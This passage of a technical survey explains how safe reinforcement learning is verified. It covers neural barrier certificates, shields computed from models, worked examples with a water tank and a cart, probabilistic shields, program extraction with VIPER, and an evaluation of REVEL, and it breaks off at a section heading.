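Lechner and colleagues and Žikelić and colleagues check a grid of points instead, and rely on Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Ld when its input moves by a distance d. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. It changes the action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V times that. The verifier therefore requires

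E[V(x′)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

at every grid point, and this ensures that V falls in expectation everywhere in between. If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.03.

The expected value also needs a sound bound, because averaging over sampled disturbances gives only an estimate. Lechner and colleagues divide the range of disturbances into cells, bound V on each cell by interval propagation, and weight the bounds by the cells' probabilities.

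The grid is uniform over the state space, so its number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lechner and colleagues verified two systems with two variables each, a pendulum and a linear system, both with random disturbances. The linear system needed a grid five times finer and took about three times as long.

In three-hour runs, the highest probabilities Žikelić and colleagues could certify with their method were 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task. A simpler method, which first proves that the system reaches its target and then computes a safety bound, gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two and failed on the third. The proofs from the first method hold for unlimited time, but they cannot rule out a failure rate of 7 to 10%, which is far too high for an aircraft or a medical device.

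### Systems with thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues have certified much larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any of its variables rises. Traffic density above a limit meets this condition, but a track with an unsafe region at each end doesn't, because a cart at the unsafe position −1.5 becomes safe by moving up to 0.

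For such systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that if any barrier function exists, so does a monotone one. They build B from non-negative weights and maximum and minimum operations, which makes it monotone, and divide the state space into boxes. Let a be a box's lowest corner, b its highest, and b′ the next state from b under the largest disturbance. For K = 1, the verifier only has to check in each box that if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(b′) ≤ δ. This is enough because any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ also has B(a) ≤ δ, and its next state x′ is no higher than b′ in any variable, so B(x′) ≤ B(b′) ≤ δ.

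Checking a finite number of corners therefore covers every state, so here zero training loss is a proof. The method needs a simulator rather than the equations, but someone has to know that the system is monotone, because a finite number of simulator queries can't establish that.

| System | State variables | K | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
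| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosome flow in a cell | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Oscillators connected like a European power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Alavi and colleagues compared their method with a Lipschitz grid and with Fossil 2.0, a tool that runs the learn-and-check loop with general-purpose solvers. All three succeeded on a population model with two variables, but the grid needed a million samples and the new method needed nine. With three or more variables, the grid and Fossil 2.0 ran out of time or memory before producing a certificate. Only the new method exploits monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much that assumption helps.

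Monotone problems are also easier than their size suggests. In these benchmarks, the initial states form a box. The highest run starts at the box's top corner and receives the largest disturbance at every step. No other run ever exceeds it in any variable, so if it stays out of the unsafe set, all runs do. One simulation is therefore enough to decide safety for any fixed number of steps. If the highest run ever returns to its starting point or below, that simulation also decides safety for all time.

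In the oscillator network, every oscillator has its own control input. Because the system is monotone, the lowest input is always the safest, so if any controller can keep the network safe, one that always applies the lowest input can too. The result shows that a learned certificate can cover thousands of variables, but it isn't much evidence about policies that have to steer between hazards. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Such embeddings typically track an upper and a lower bound for each variable, which can bring back the looseness of interval methods, and the benchmarks here were all monotone already.

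### When the search fails

If the loop runs out of time, the result is "unknown". In principle, every safe system has a barrier function that is 0 on all reachable states and 1 everywhere else. But the network may be unable to represent that function, training may not find it, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to confirm it.

Alavi and colleagues tried two other monotone network designs on the 2,000-variable population model and the 1,000-variable traffic model. Neither produced a certificate within 12 hours, although the certificates from the successful design prove that both systems are safe.

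The choice of samples matters too. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that as the number of variables grows, the region of attraction fills a vanishing share of the box, so random samples almost always fall outside it. With 20 variables, for example, a ball that touches every side of the box fills about one part in 40 million. The method therefore chooses samples with gradient steps and gradually enlarges the training region.

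A search for a certificate can fail because of the policy. When Žikelić and colleagues gave policies only a fifth of the usual initial training and then kept them fixed, they found no certificates for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% they obtained with full initial training, so these figures depend on how the search went as well as how safe the task is.

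None of these failures shows that a policy was unsafe, because a counterexample in the loop is a state where the candidate certificate violates a condition, and that state may be harmless. In the interval search, for example, the first counterexample was a cart moving from 0.1 to 0.15 on a track that extends to 1.5.

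## How does a shield keep a learner safe while it explores?

The learn-and-check loop ends with a proof about only the final policy. That is enough if training happens entirely in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. If the learner trains on a real machine, every earlier policy must be safe too. Engineers could in principle verify each revision before the machine uses it, but training may change the weights thousands of times an hour, and a single proof can take hours.

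A shield checks each action the learner proposes instead of checking the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically before training and use it during learning.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

For example, a tank might have safe levels of 1 to 4. At each step, a controller either opens the inlet valve, which unpredictably raises the level by 1 or 2, or shuts it, which lowers the level by 1. The tank is dry at 0 and overflows at 5 or more.

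For any model with finitely many states, the computation goes as follows:

1. Start with the set W of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit every action whose possible next states all lie in W.

| Level | "Open" leads to | "Shut" leads to | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
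| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | open or shut |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 | shut |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 | shut |

Here every level has at least one safe action, so the first pass removes nothing. Now consider a smaller tank where only levels 1 and 2 are safe. At level 1, opening the valve could raise the level to 3 and shutting it would drain the tank, so the first pass removes level 1. At level 2, shutting the valve now leads outside W and opening it causes an overflow, so the second pass removes level 2. W is then empty, so no controller can keep this tank safe and no shield for it exists.

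The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the state must include how long the valve has held its current setting. If the controller shuts the valve at 3 litres, the tank could empty before the valve may reopen. The algorithm finds this by working backwards. It removes the state with 1 litre and one second left to wait, then the state with 2 litres and two seconds left, so it no longer permits shutting the valve at 3 litres. The finished shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, and doesn't let the controller open it above 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The model has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

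### Why the learner's network doesn't matter

Suppose the system starts in W, the model includes every next state that can really occur, and the shield receives the correct state. Then no learner behind the shield ever reaches an unsafe state, because W is an inductive invariant. In any state in W, the shield permits at least one action, and every permitted action leads to another state in W.

This argument doesn't depend on how the learner picks its action. The guarantee holds even if the learner's network is untrained, has a billion weights or adds unbounded noise to its output. Each policy π₀, π₁, …, π_m is therefore safe when combined with the shield. The method doesn't require a safe initial policy, but it does require someone to supply the model.

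Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action creates a risk of violation whatever the learner does afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous, so the shield can block actions that would do no harm. For example, it would block opening the valve in the small tank at level 3 even if the valve always added exactly 1.

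### Before or after the learner chooses

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

When a shield replaces an action, the learner needs a rule for which action the reward counts toward. Suppose the learner proposes "open" at level 3, the shield shuts the valve instead, and a good reward follows. If the learner credits that reward to "open", it may come to prefer opening the valve at level 3. If it records a penalty for "open", it will tend to avoid the action, but the final policy isn't guaranteed to. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training in both cases.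 The proof covers the network and the shield together, and the network alone may be unsafe.

A shield doesn't stop a learning algorithm from converging if the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed. The environment and the shield then form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one. The learner must be able to observe any extra state the shield uses, such as how long the valve has held its setting. The argument doesn't cover shields that change during training.

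### Monitors derived from a proof

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed in a table. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, instead derive the permitted actions from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic. They use ModelPlex, which Teuber and colleagues later used to check trained networks, to produce two formulas that a computer can evaluate at every step. The first, the controller monitor, is true if the controller that was proved safe could have taken the proposed action. The second, the model monitor, is true if the state changed after the last action in a way that the model's equations allow.

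Their simplest example is a car on a straight line that can either coast or accelerate at a fixed rate A. The safety property is that the car never rolls backwards. The controller monitor accepts only those two actions. If A is 2 metres per second squared and the car is moving at 10 metres per second, the model predicts that after one second of acceleration it will have travelled 11 metres and be moving at 12 metres per second. If its speed is actually 9, perhaps because the road goes uphill, the model monitor returns false. This version requires exact agreement, so the model would have to allow a range of values for a real car with imperfect sensors.

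While the model monitor remains true, the learner chooses only among actions that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model monitor is true at every step, every state the learner reaches is safe. This result holds both during training and for the trained policy.

### When the real system departs from the model

Once the model monitor returns false, the guarantee ends and the algorithm lets the learner take any action. The safety proof relied on equations that have turned out to be wrong, so an action that the controller monitor blocks may be the one that avoids an accident. Fulton and Platzer turn the model monitor into a measure of how far the system has strayed from the model, and use it as a reward to guide the learner back. In their cruise control experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe states, but they call the results preliminary, and the reward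 adds no guarantee.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield behaves similarly. Their algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield permits every action from then on.

A model monitor may detect a departure from the model too late to prevent a failure. Suppose the small tank leaks, so that shutting the valve now lowers the level by 2. The shield still permits "shut" at level 2, and the tank runs dry in one step, before the monitor can detect the discrepancy. If the controller had first shut the valve at level 4, the monitor would have detected the leak with water still in the tank.

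*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that every remaining candidate permits, and it discards any candidate that an observation contradicts. Engineers can produce the candidates with "verification-preserving model updates", which change the equations, the control program and the proof together. One version of the algorithm favours actions that help eliminate candidates.

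Suppose one candidate model of the tank has an open valve adding exactly 1 and another has it adding exactly 2. At level 3, only the first permits "open", so the learner has to shut the valve. If the level later rises by 1 when the valve opens, the learner discards the second candidate and may open the valve at level 3 from then on. This is safe only if the remaining candidate is correct. If the rise in fact varies between 1 and 2, the tank can overflow the next time the valve opens at level 3. The method also needs at least one action that all remaining candidates permit, which becomes harder to ensure as engineers add more of them. (Learning a model from data raises further questions about how much confidence it deserves.)

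### Shields that allow some risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft may behave in any way, so a worst-case shield for it might not exist. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes shields that use a probabilistic model instead. Such a shield permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the learner behaves as safely as possible after that action. The horizon h matters because small risks add up. A system with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

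Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk of a run. In one example, a run has four steps, and at each step the learner can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails 10% of the time. The total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield permits B at the first step, because taking A from then on would keep the total at 10%. If B succeeds, the shield repeats the calculation at the next step and permits B again. A learner that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

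Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can both enforce the limit and permit every policy that meets it. In their counterexample, the limit is 50%. A coin toss sends the system to the left or the right, and on each side one action is harmless and the other leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the harmful action on only one side fails half the time, so it meets the limit. A shield that permits both such policies has to permit the harmful action on both sides, so it also permits a policy that always fails. The shield observes only one side in any single run, so it can't determine what the policy would have done on the other.

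Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that enforce the limit and permit as much as they can. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices, each with the history that led to it. It adds a choice only if the riskiest policy the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. In the coin-toss example, the method would add whichever harmful action appears first in the log and reject the other.

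The tests covered four models with up to 87,000 states. The table gives results under a 20% limit on total risk for policies trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. The worst-case shield permits no risk. The local shield blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount. "Allowed" is the share of the policy's choices that a shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk with no shield | Worst-case shield: allowed | Local shield: risk / allowed | Constructed shield: risk / allowed |
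|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

In the corridor, the policy already met the limit without a shield, but the worst-case shield still overruled 98% of its choices. The local shield exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks, although on the large drone task it was safer and more permissive than the constructed shield. The benefit of the constructed shield also depends on the limit. At 5%, it allowed 25.9% of choices on the small drone task, and in the corridor it allowed no more than the worst-case shield. All these results assume that the model's probabilities are known exactly.

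### Checking that a backup can still recover

Model predictive shielding checks actions as the system runs instead of computing a table of safe states in advance. It needs a backup policy, such as full braking, and a set of states where the backup can keep the system safe forever, such as standing still. Before the system takes a proposed action, the shield simulates taking it for one step and then following the backup policy. If the simulated run reaches the safe set without a violation, the shield permits the action. Otherwise it uses the backup immediately.

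Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The learner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one second. This would leave the car 19 metres from the wall, moving at 12 metres per second. It needs 14.4 metres to stop from that speed, so the shield permits the action. The learner then proposes to coast for a second, which would leave only 7 metres for a stop that still needs 14.4. The shield rejects this and brakes instead, while the car still has room to stop.

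The guarantee again follows by induction. If the car starts in a state from which braking works, every action the shield permits leads to another such state, so the backup is always available. One simulated run is enough only if the model is deterministic. With disturbances, the check has to cover every possible run, for example by computing reachable sets. Könighofer and colleagues mention a shield by Kochdumper and colleagues that uses zonotopes in this way to correct a learner's actions.

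The shield has to finish its check within each control step. A better backup policy lets the learner do more. If a car's backup policy can only brake, the shield must keep the car from approaching an obstacle too fast to stop in time, even if the car could safely swerve.

### Model size and the effect on learning

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states. The backward search for a worst-case shield takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten of the small tanks have about a million combinations of levels, and thirty have about 10¹⁸. If the tanks don't affect each other, each can have its own shield. Engineers can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. A drone's shield can ignore the drone's delivery destination, and Alshiekh and colleagues'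 shield for a simulated car used only information about which sides of the car were close to a wall.

A shield often speeds up learning because the learner doesn't waste time on unsafe actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to performance.

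Könighofer and colleagues report two newer experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In one, the drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model represented as trying to collide with it. The shielded learner never violated the safety specification, and it converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed to reach a similar reward.

In the other experiment, wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5%, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With ε set to 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield. It flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around a building and earned a lower reward. Shields with lower values of ε had fewer violations, so the shorter route carried some extra risk. These are small grid worlds, and they don't show how often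 a shield would help in a more realistic task.

A shield can also slow learning. It may keep the learner away from states that would help it generalise, or block the only efficient route to the goal. A post-shield that keeps replacing actions may leave the learner with little experience of the results of its own choices.

Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

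### Safe actions don't guarantee progress

Suppose the task is to fill the small tank to level 4. The shield permits "open" only at levels 1 and 2, so the tank can reach level 4 only if it rises by 2 from level 2. A learner that always shuts the valve at level 2 never violates the safety specification but also never reaches level 4. Even a learner that always opens the valve at level 2 may fail, because the model allows every rise to be 1. The level would then alternate between 2 and 3 forever.

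If a safety property fails, a finite record of the run is enough to show it. "The tank eventually reaches level 4" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because however long the tank has taken, it may still get there later. Adding a deadline, such as ten steps, turns it into a safety property, which the algorithm for computing shields can handle. For this tank, the algorithm would find that no shield can guarantee reaching level 4 by the deadline from levels 1 to 3.

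Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can sometimes ensure progress if it blocks only actions that make the goal impossible, such as draining a drone's battery before the drone arrives. This requires an assumption about the learner, for example that it keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. In the tank, suppose a random half of all rises are 2. The level returns to 2 within three steps, and each visit gives the learner another chance to open the valve, so the learner eventually reaches level 4 with probability 1.

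Without such an assumption, the shield would have to force the learner towards the goal, and it's hard to decide when. If the shield intervenes early, it may override a learner that was about to succeed. One approach penalizes each intervention and each violation to try to balance the two.

A shield also doesn't show whether the learner is improving. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes separate monitors for this. One uses recorded transitions to estimate how uncertain the policy's expected reward still is. In a fictional example about scheduling police patrols, it reports success once the estimated bias is below 5% of the expected reward, and the standard deviation below 2%, in all 18 states. It can't produce a result until the learner has tried every action in every state at least once. A shielded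 learner never carries out the blocked actions, so the monitor would have to exclude them from the calculation.

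## Can the shield be improved while the policy learns?

A shield computed before training usually stays the same while the learner improves. If its designer was cautious, it will still block harmless actions at the end of training, and the actions it substitutes will be as crude as they were at the start. Improving it requires turning what the network has learned into a form that a verifier can handle, then proving the result safe before the learner depends on it. The first step is to extract a simple program from the network. Researchers initially did this with networks that had finished training.

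### Extracting a program from a trained network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to copy a neural policy. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pole's angle is below a certain value, and each path through the tests ends in a single action. A verifier therefore has no layers of nonlinear units to bound.

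Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats three steps:

1. Run the system under the current tree and record the states it visits. (In the first round, the network is in control.)
2. Record which action the network would choose in each of these states.
3. Train a new tree on all the data so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost the most.

The tree has to be in control because its mistakes lead to states the network would never enter, and it needs examples of how to recover from those states. The weighting keeps the tree small. To get a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

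Bastani and colleagues attempted a proof on a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. They then used the SMT solver Z3 to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. If so, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns. Z3 found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. After they either added one node to the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, Z3 proved in about 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

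The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues note that they can't know whether it fails on others. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

They also verified a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the motion. Such a short check can miss later failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new trees with VIPER on a standard version of the task and selected three with nearly perfect scores. All three passed a ten-step check, but two failed in simulation before step 200. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

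Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network in use. They search for a simple program that approximates it and an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. The program acts as a shield, taking over when the network proposes an action that could take the system outside the invariant. In their pendulum experiment, the network alone was unsafe in 60 runs, and the shielded network in none. The proof covers the network only while the program shields it. Both methods extract the program after training, so neither protects a system that is still learning.

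### A network guarded by a program

Anderson and colleagues moved the extraction into the training loop. Their method, REVEL, uses policies of the form

h(s) = if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ then f(s) else g(s).

Here f is a neural network and g is the shield, a program simple enough to verify. The set φ is an inductive invariant that proves g safe. Before each action, the policy uses the worst-case model P# to compute every state the network's proposed action could lead to. If all of these states lie in φ, the policy takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the shield's action.

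For the cart (x′ = x + a + w, with action a and |w| ≤ 0.1), we can use the earlier policy −0.5x as the shield g and its invariant |x| ≤ 1 as φ. Suppose the cart is at x = 0.8.

- If the network proposes 0.3, the next position could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2. This is not inside φ, so the shield's action, −0.4, replaces the proposal and takes the cart to between 0.3 and 0.5.
- If the network proposes 0.05, the next position lies between 0.75 and 0.95. This is inside φ, so the cart takes the proposed action, even though the shield would have done something quite different.

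At this position, the policy accepts any proposal from −1.7 to 0.1, so the network can behave very differently from the shield as long as it keeps the cart inside the invariant.

### Why every intermediate policy is safe

The proof shows that φ is an inductive invariant for h as well as for g. It already contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones, so one only has to show that h can't leave it. Take any state s in φ. There are two cases:

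- The system takes the network's action. It does so only if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, so every possible next state is in φ.
- The system takes the shield's action. Because φ is an invariant for g, every possible next state is again in φ.

As with a fixed shield, the proof holds for any f, so every policy that training produces is safe with the same g and φ. At each step, the policy only has to run the network once, add any exploration noise, and check the resulting action.

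A new shield needs a new proof. Suppose the learner replaces g and φ with g′ and φ′, where φ′ is an inductive invariant for g′. The same two cases then show that the new policy is safe from every initial state. However, φ′ may not contain all of φ. If φ is |x| ≤ 1.4 and φ′ is |x| ≤ 1, the old proof covers a cart at 1.3 but the new one does not. The learner should therefore replace the shield between runs, when the system is back in an initial state.

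### Lift, update and project

REVEL starts with a shield g₀ and an invariant φ₀ that a person has built by hand. It then repeats three steps.

The *lift* step trains a network to imitate the shield g, so that learning starts from behaviour that is already reasonable.

The *update* step improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning while g and φ stay fixed.

The *project* step searches for a new, provably safe shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible. It returns this shield and its invariant, and the next *lift* step starts from both.

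A NeurIPS reviewer of Anderson and colleagues' paper objected that the lift step might turn a safe policy into an unsafe one, because imitation learning doesn't guarantee that the network reproduces the shield exactly. The two-case proof answers this objection because it depends only on g and φ. Suppose the network copies the shield so badly that it proposes +0.4 at x = 0.8 instead of −0.4. The cart could then end up between 1.1 and 1.3, so the policy rejects the proposal and uses the shield. A bad copy can slow down learning, but it can't make the policy unsafe. After the rebuttal, the reviewer called the concern fully resolved.

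The project step can help by producing a better g, which gives better actions whenever the shield takes over, or a larger φ, which makes the shield take over less often. For example, |x| ≤ 1.4 is also an invariant for −0.5x, because a cart that starts in it ends up within 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the centre. With this invariant, the cart at 0.8 could have taken the proposed action of 0.3.

The project step is meant to produce a shield that resembles the current policy, so neither improvement is guaranteed. As the algorithm is written, each lift also replaces the old network with a copy of the new shield, so anything the network had learned that the shield can't express is lost and must be learned again.

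### Verifying a whole box of controllers at once

The difficult part is to find a shield that imitates the network and is also provably safe. Anderson and colleagues use piecewise-linear shields, which divide the state space into regions and apply a linear controller in each. To train one of these controllers, REVEL adjusts its coefficients by gradient descent, and any adjustment could make it unsafe. Instead of verifying the controllers one at a time, REVEL verifies a box of them:

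1. Choose a box of coefficients around the current controller, larger than one gradient step.
2. Search the box for unsafe controllers and trim it to remove them. Continue until a verifier proves that every controller left in the box is safe.
3. Take a gradient step towards the network's behaviour.
4. If the step leaves the box, move the controller back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat with a new box around the new controller.

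The proof in step 2 uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Interval propagation does much the same for networks.

On the cart, a linear controller has the form a = θx, and the shield −0.5x has θ = −0.5. Suppose the first box is −1 ≤ θ ≤ 0. It contains θ = 0, which never corrects the cart's position and lets a disturbance push it from 1 to 1.1. REVEL might trim the box to −0.8 ≤ θ ≤ −0.2. The next position is (1 + θ)x + w, and 1 + θ now lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many controllers in the box keep the cart within 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the centre from anywhere in |x| ≤ 1.

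If the next gradient step gives θ = −0.15, REVEL moves θ back to −0.2. The box around that controller might be −0.3 ≤ θ ≤ −0.1, which is also safe, so the following step can reach −0.15. Over many steps, the controller can move far from where it started, although each proof covers only a small neighbourhood.

Splitting a region gives the shield more freedom. A controller for the whole interval |x| ≤ 1 must pull the cart inwards. With a separate piece for positions between 0 and 0.5, θ can be as high as 0.8 there, since even a cart at 0.5 then moves only to 0.9, and the disturbance adds at most 0.1. REVEL tries several splits and keeps the new shield if it is closer to the current policy. Another reviewer asked whether this would work with many state variables, where the number of regions could become very large.

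### The regret bound

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the shields perform. Let J be the expected total cost of a policy, with later costs counting for less. Let g₁, …, g_T be the shields from T rounds, and g* the best policy of the same restricted kind. Then

E[(1/T) Σ J(g_t)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ).

The left-hand side is the expected regret, meaning the average extra cost of the shields compared with g*. The terms on the right are:

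- σ, the amount of random variation in the gradient estimates;
- ε, the error in the project step;
- β, the bias that comes from estimating gradients from samples;
- L_J, a limit on how fast the gradient of J can change;
- ζ, an upper limit on how often the shield takes over.

More rounds reduce only the 1/T term, so the bound never falls below roughly σ√ε + β + L_J ζ. The experiments used only five new shields per run. With T = 5, the first term is at least 0.45σ even if the project step is exact, so the theorem guarantees little for runs of that length.

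The theorem compares the average performance of the shields with that of the best possible shield. It doesn't bound the performance of the last shield or of h_T, the final policy that REVEL returns. It therefore gives no reason to expect the network to outperform the shield, although the experiments can test this.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes that J is convex, which means that if two policies are combined by averaging their actions in every state, J for the resulting policy is no higher than the average of J for the two. One of the benchmarks, obstacle2, shows why this is doubtful. A robot has to travel from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, with an obstacle in the middle. The layout is symmetrical, so going up and then right has the same J as going right and then up, but the average of these two policies drives the robot diagonally into the obstacle. If J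 includes a penalty for hitting it, J isn't convex. If J has no such penalty, the averaged policy may have a low J but is unsafe, so the set of safe policies isn't convex. The theory also treats the shields as a subspace of all policies, which would have to be convex. A subspace also contains every multiple of its members, but ten times the safe shield −0.5x is −5x, which would throw the cart from 1 to about −4.

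Two other assumptions contradict each other if read literally. The policies must form a vector space, and the distance between any two must stay below some limit. But a vector space that contains a nonzero policy also contains arbitrarily large multiples of it, so the distances have no limit. Restricting the theorem to a bounded convex set of policies would avoid the contradiction, but the obstacle example shows that safe policies do not always form a convex set.

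The proof of the ζ term also has a gap. When the shield takes over, its action doesn't depend on the network, so that step contributes nothing to the network's gradient. The paper claims that the resulting bias is proportional to ζ, but its proof bounds part of the error by a constant that doesn't depend on ζ and then omits this constant from the final result.

A more direct argument closes the gap. The gradient that REVEL uses differs from the true one only in omitting the contributions from steps where the shield acts, which make up at most a fraction ζ of the total. The paper argues that each contribution is bounded, say by M, so the bias from omitting them is at most Mζ. The claim therefore holds with M in place of L_J, given the paper's other assumptions.

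None of this affects the safety proof, which doesn't use J. If the assumptions behind the regret bound fail, REVEL may learn slowly or settle on a poor policy, but each policy it tries is still safe with respect to the worst-case model.

### Ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL in simulation on ten control problems and ran each five times. They compared it with three alternatives:

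- DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, with a penalty for safety violations added to its reward;
- CPO, which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a threshold;
- a version of REVEL that never changes the initial shield.

The table gives the average number of violations per run for the first two, and the time REVEL spent on its network and its shields.

| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network (minutes) | REVEL: shields (minutes) |
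|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 | 157 |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 | 213 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 | 464 |
| Obstacle2 | 96 | 118.6 | 73 | 361 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 | 265 |

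DDPG and CPO each violated the specification in eight of the ten problems. CPO's result is consistent with its design, which tolerates some violations. The DDPG result helps answer another NeurIPS reviewer, who suggested that a high enough cost for unsafe states would reduce the problem to the ordinary one of minimising expected cost. A model-free learner discovers such a cost only by entering an unsafe state, which is too late for a real machine.

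The paper doesn't report how many violations REVEL itself had. The proof implies there were none as long as the simulator stayed within the worst-case model, so the count would have been a useful check on the hand-built models. The reviewer who raised the imitation objection had asked for this count, expecting it to be zero. The reviewer also asked how often the network is in control, which would show how large ζ is in practice, but the paper doesn't report this either.

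REVEL, which improves its shield during training, achieved lower costs than the version with a fixed shield on four of the ten problems, and the difference was large on two of them, the noisy road and the mountain car. In the cruise control example, the fixed shield made the car slow down early. REVEL closed the gap to the car in front faster and braked later without crashing, whereas DDPG and CPO both crashed.

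The mountain car result deserves some caution because one reviewer of the submitted version thought the fixed shield clearly did better, whereas in the published paper REVEL does much better. The results may have changed between versions, or the reviewer may have misread the plot, which shows cost, so lower is better. Another reviewer complained that the axes had no labels.

REVEL's costs were similar to or lower than DDPG's on seven problems and slightly higher on two. They were lower than CPO's on four problems and slightly higher on two. The safety guarantee therefore did not reduce performance much on these problems.

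### The cost of new shields

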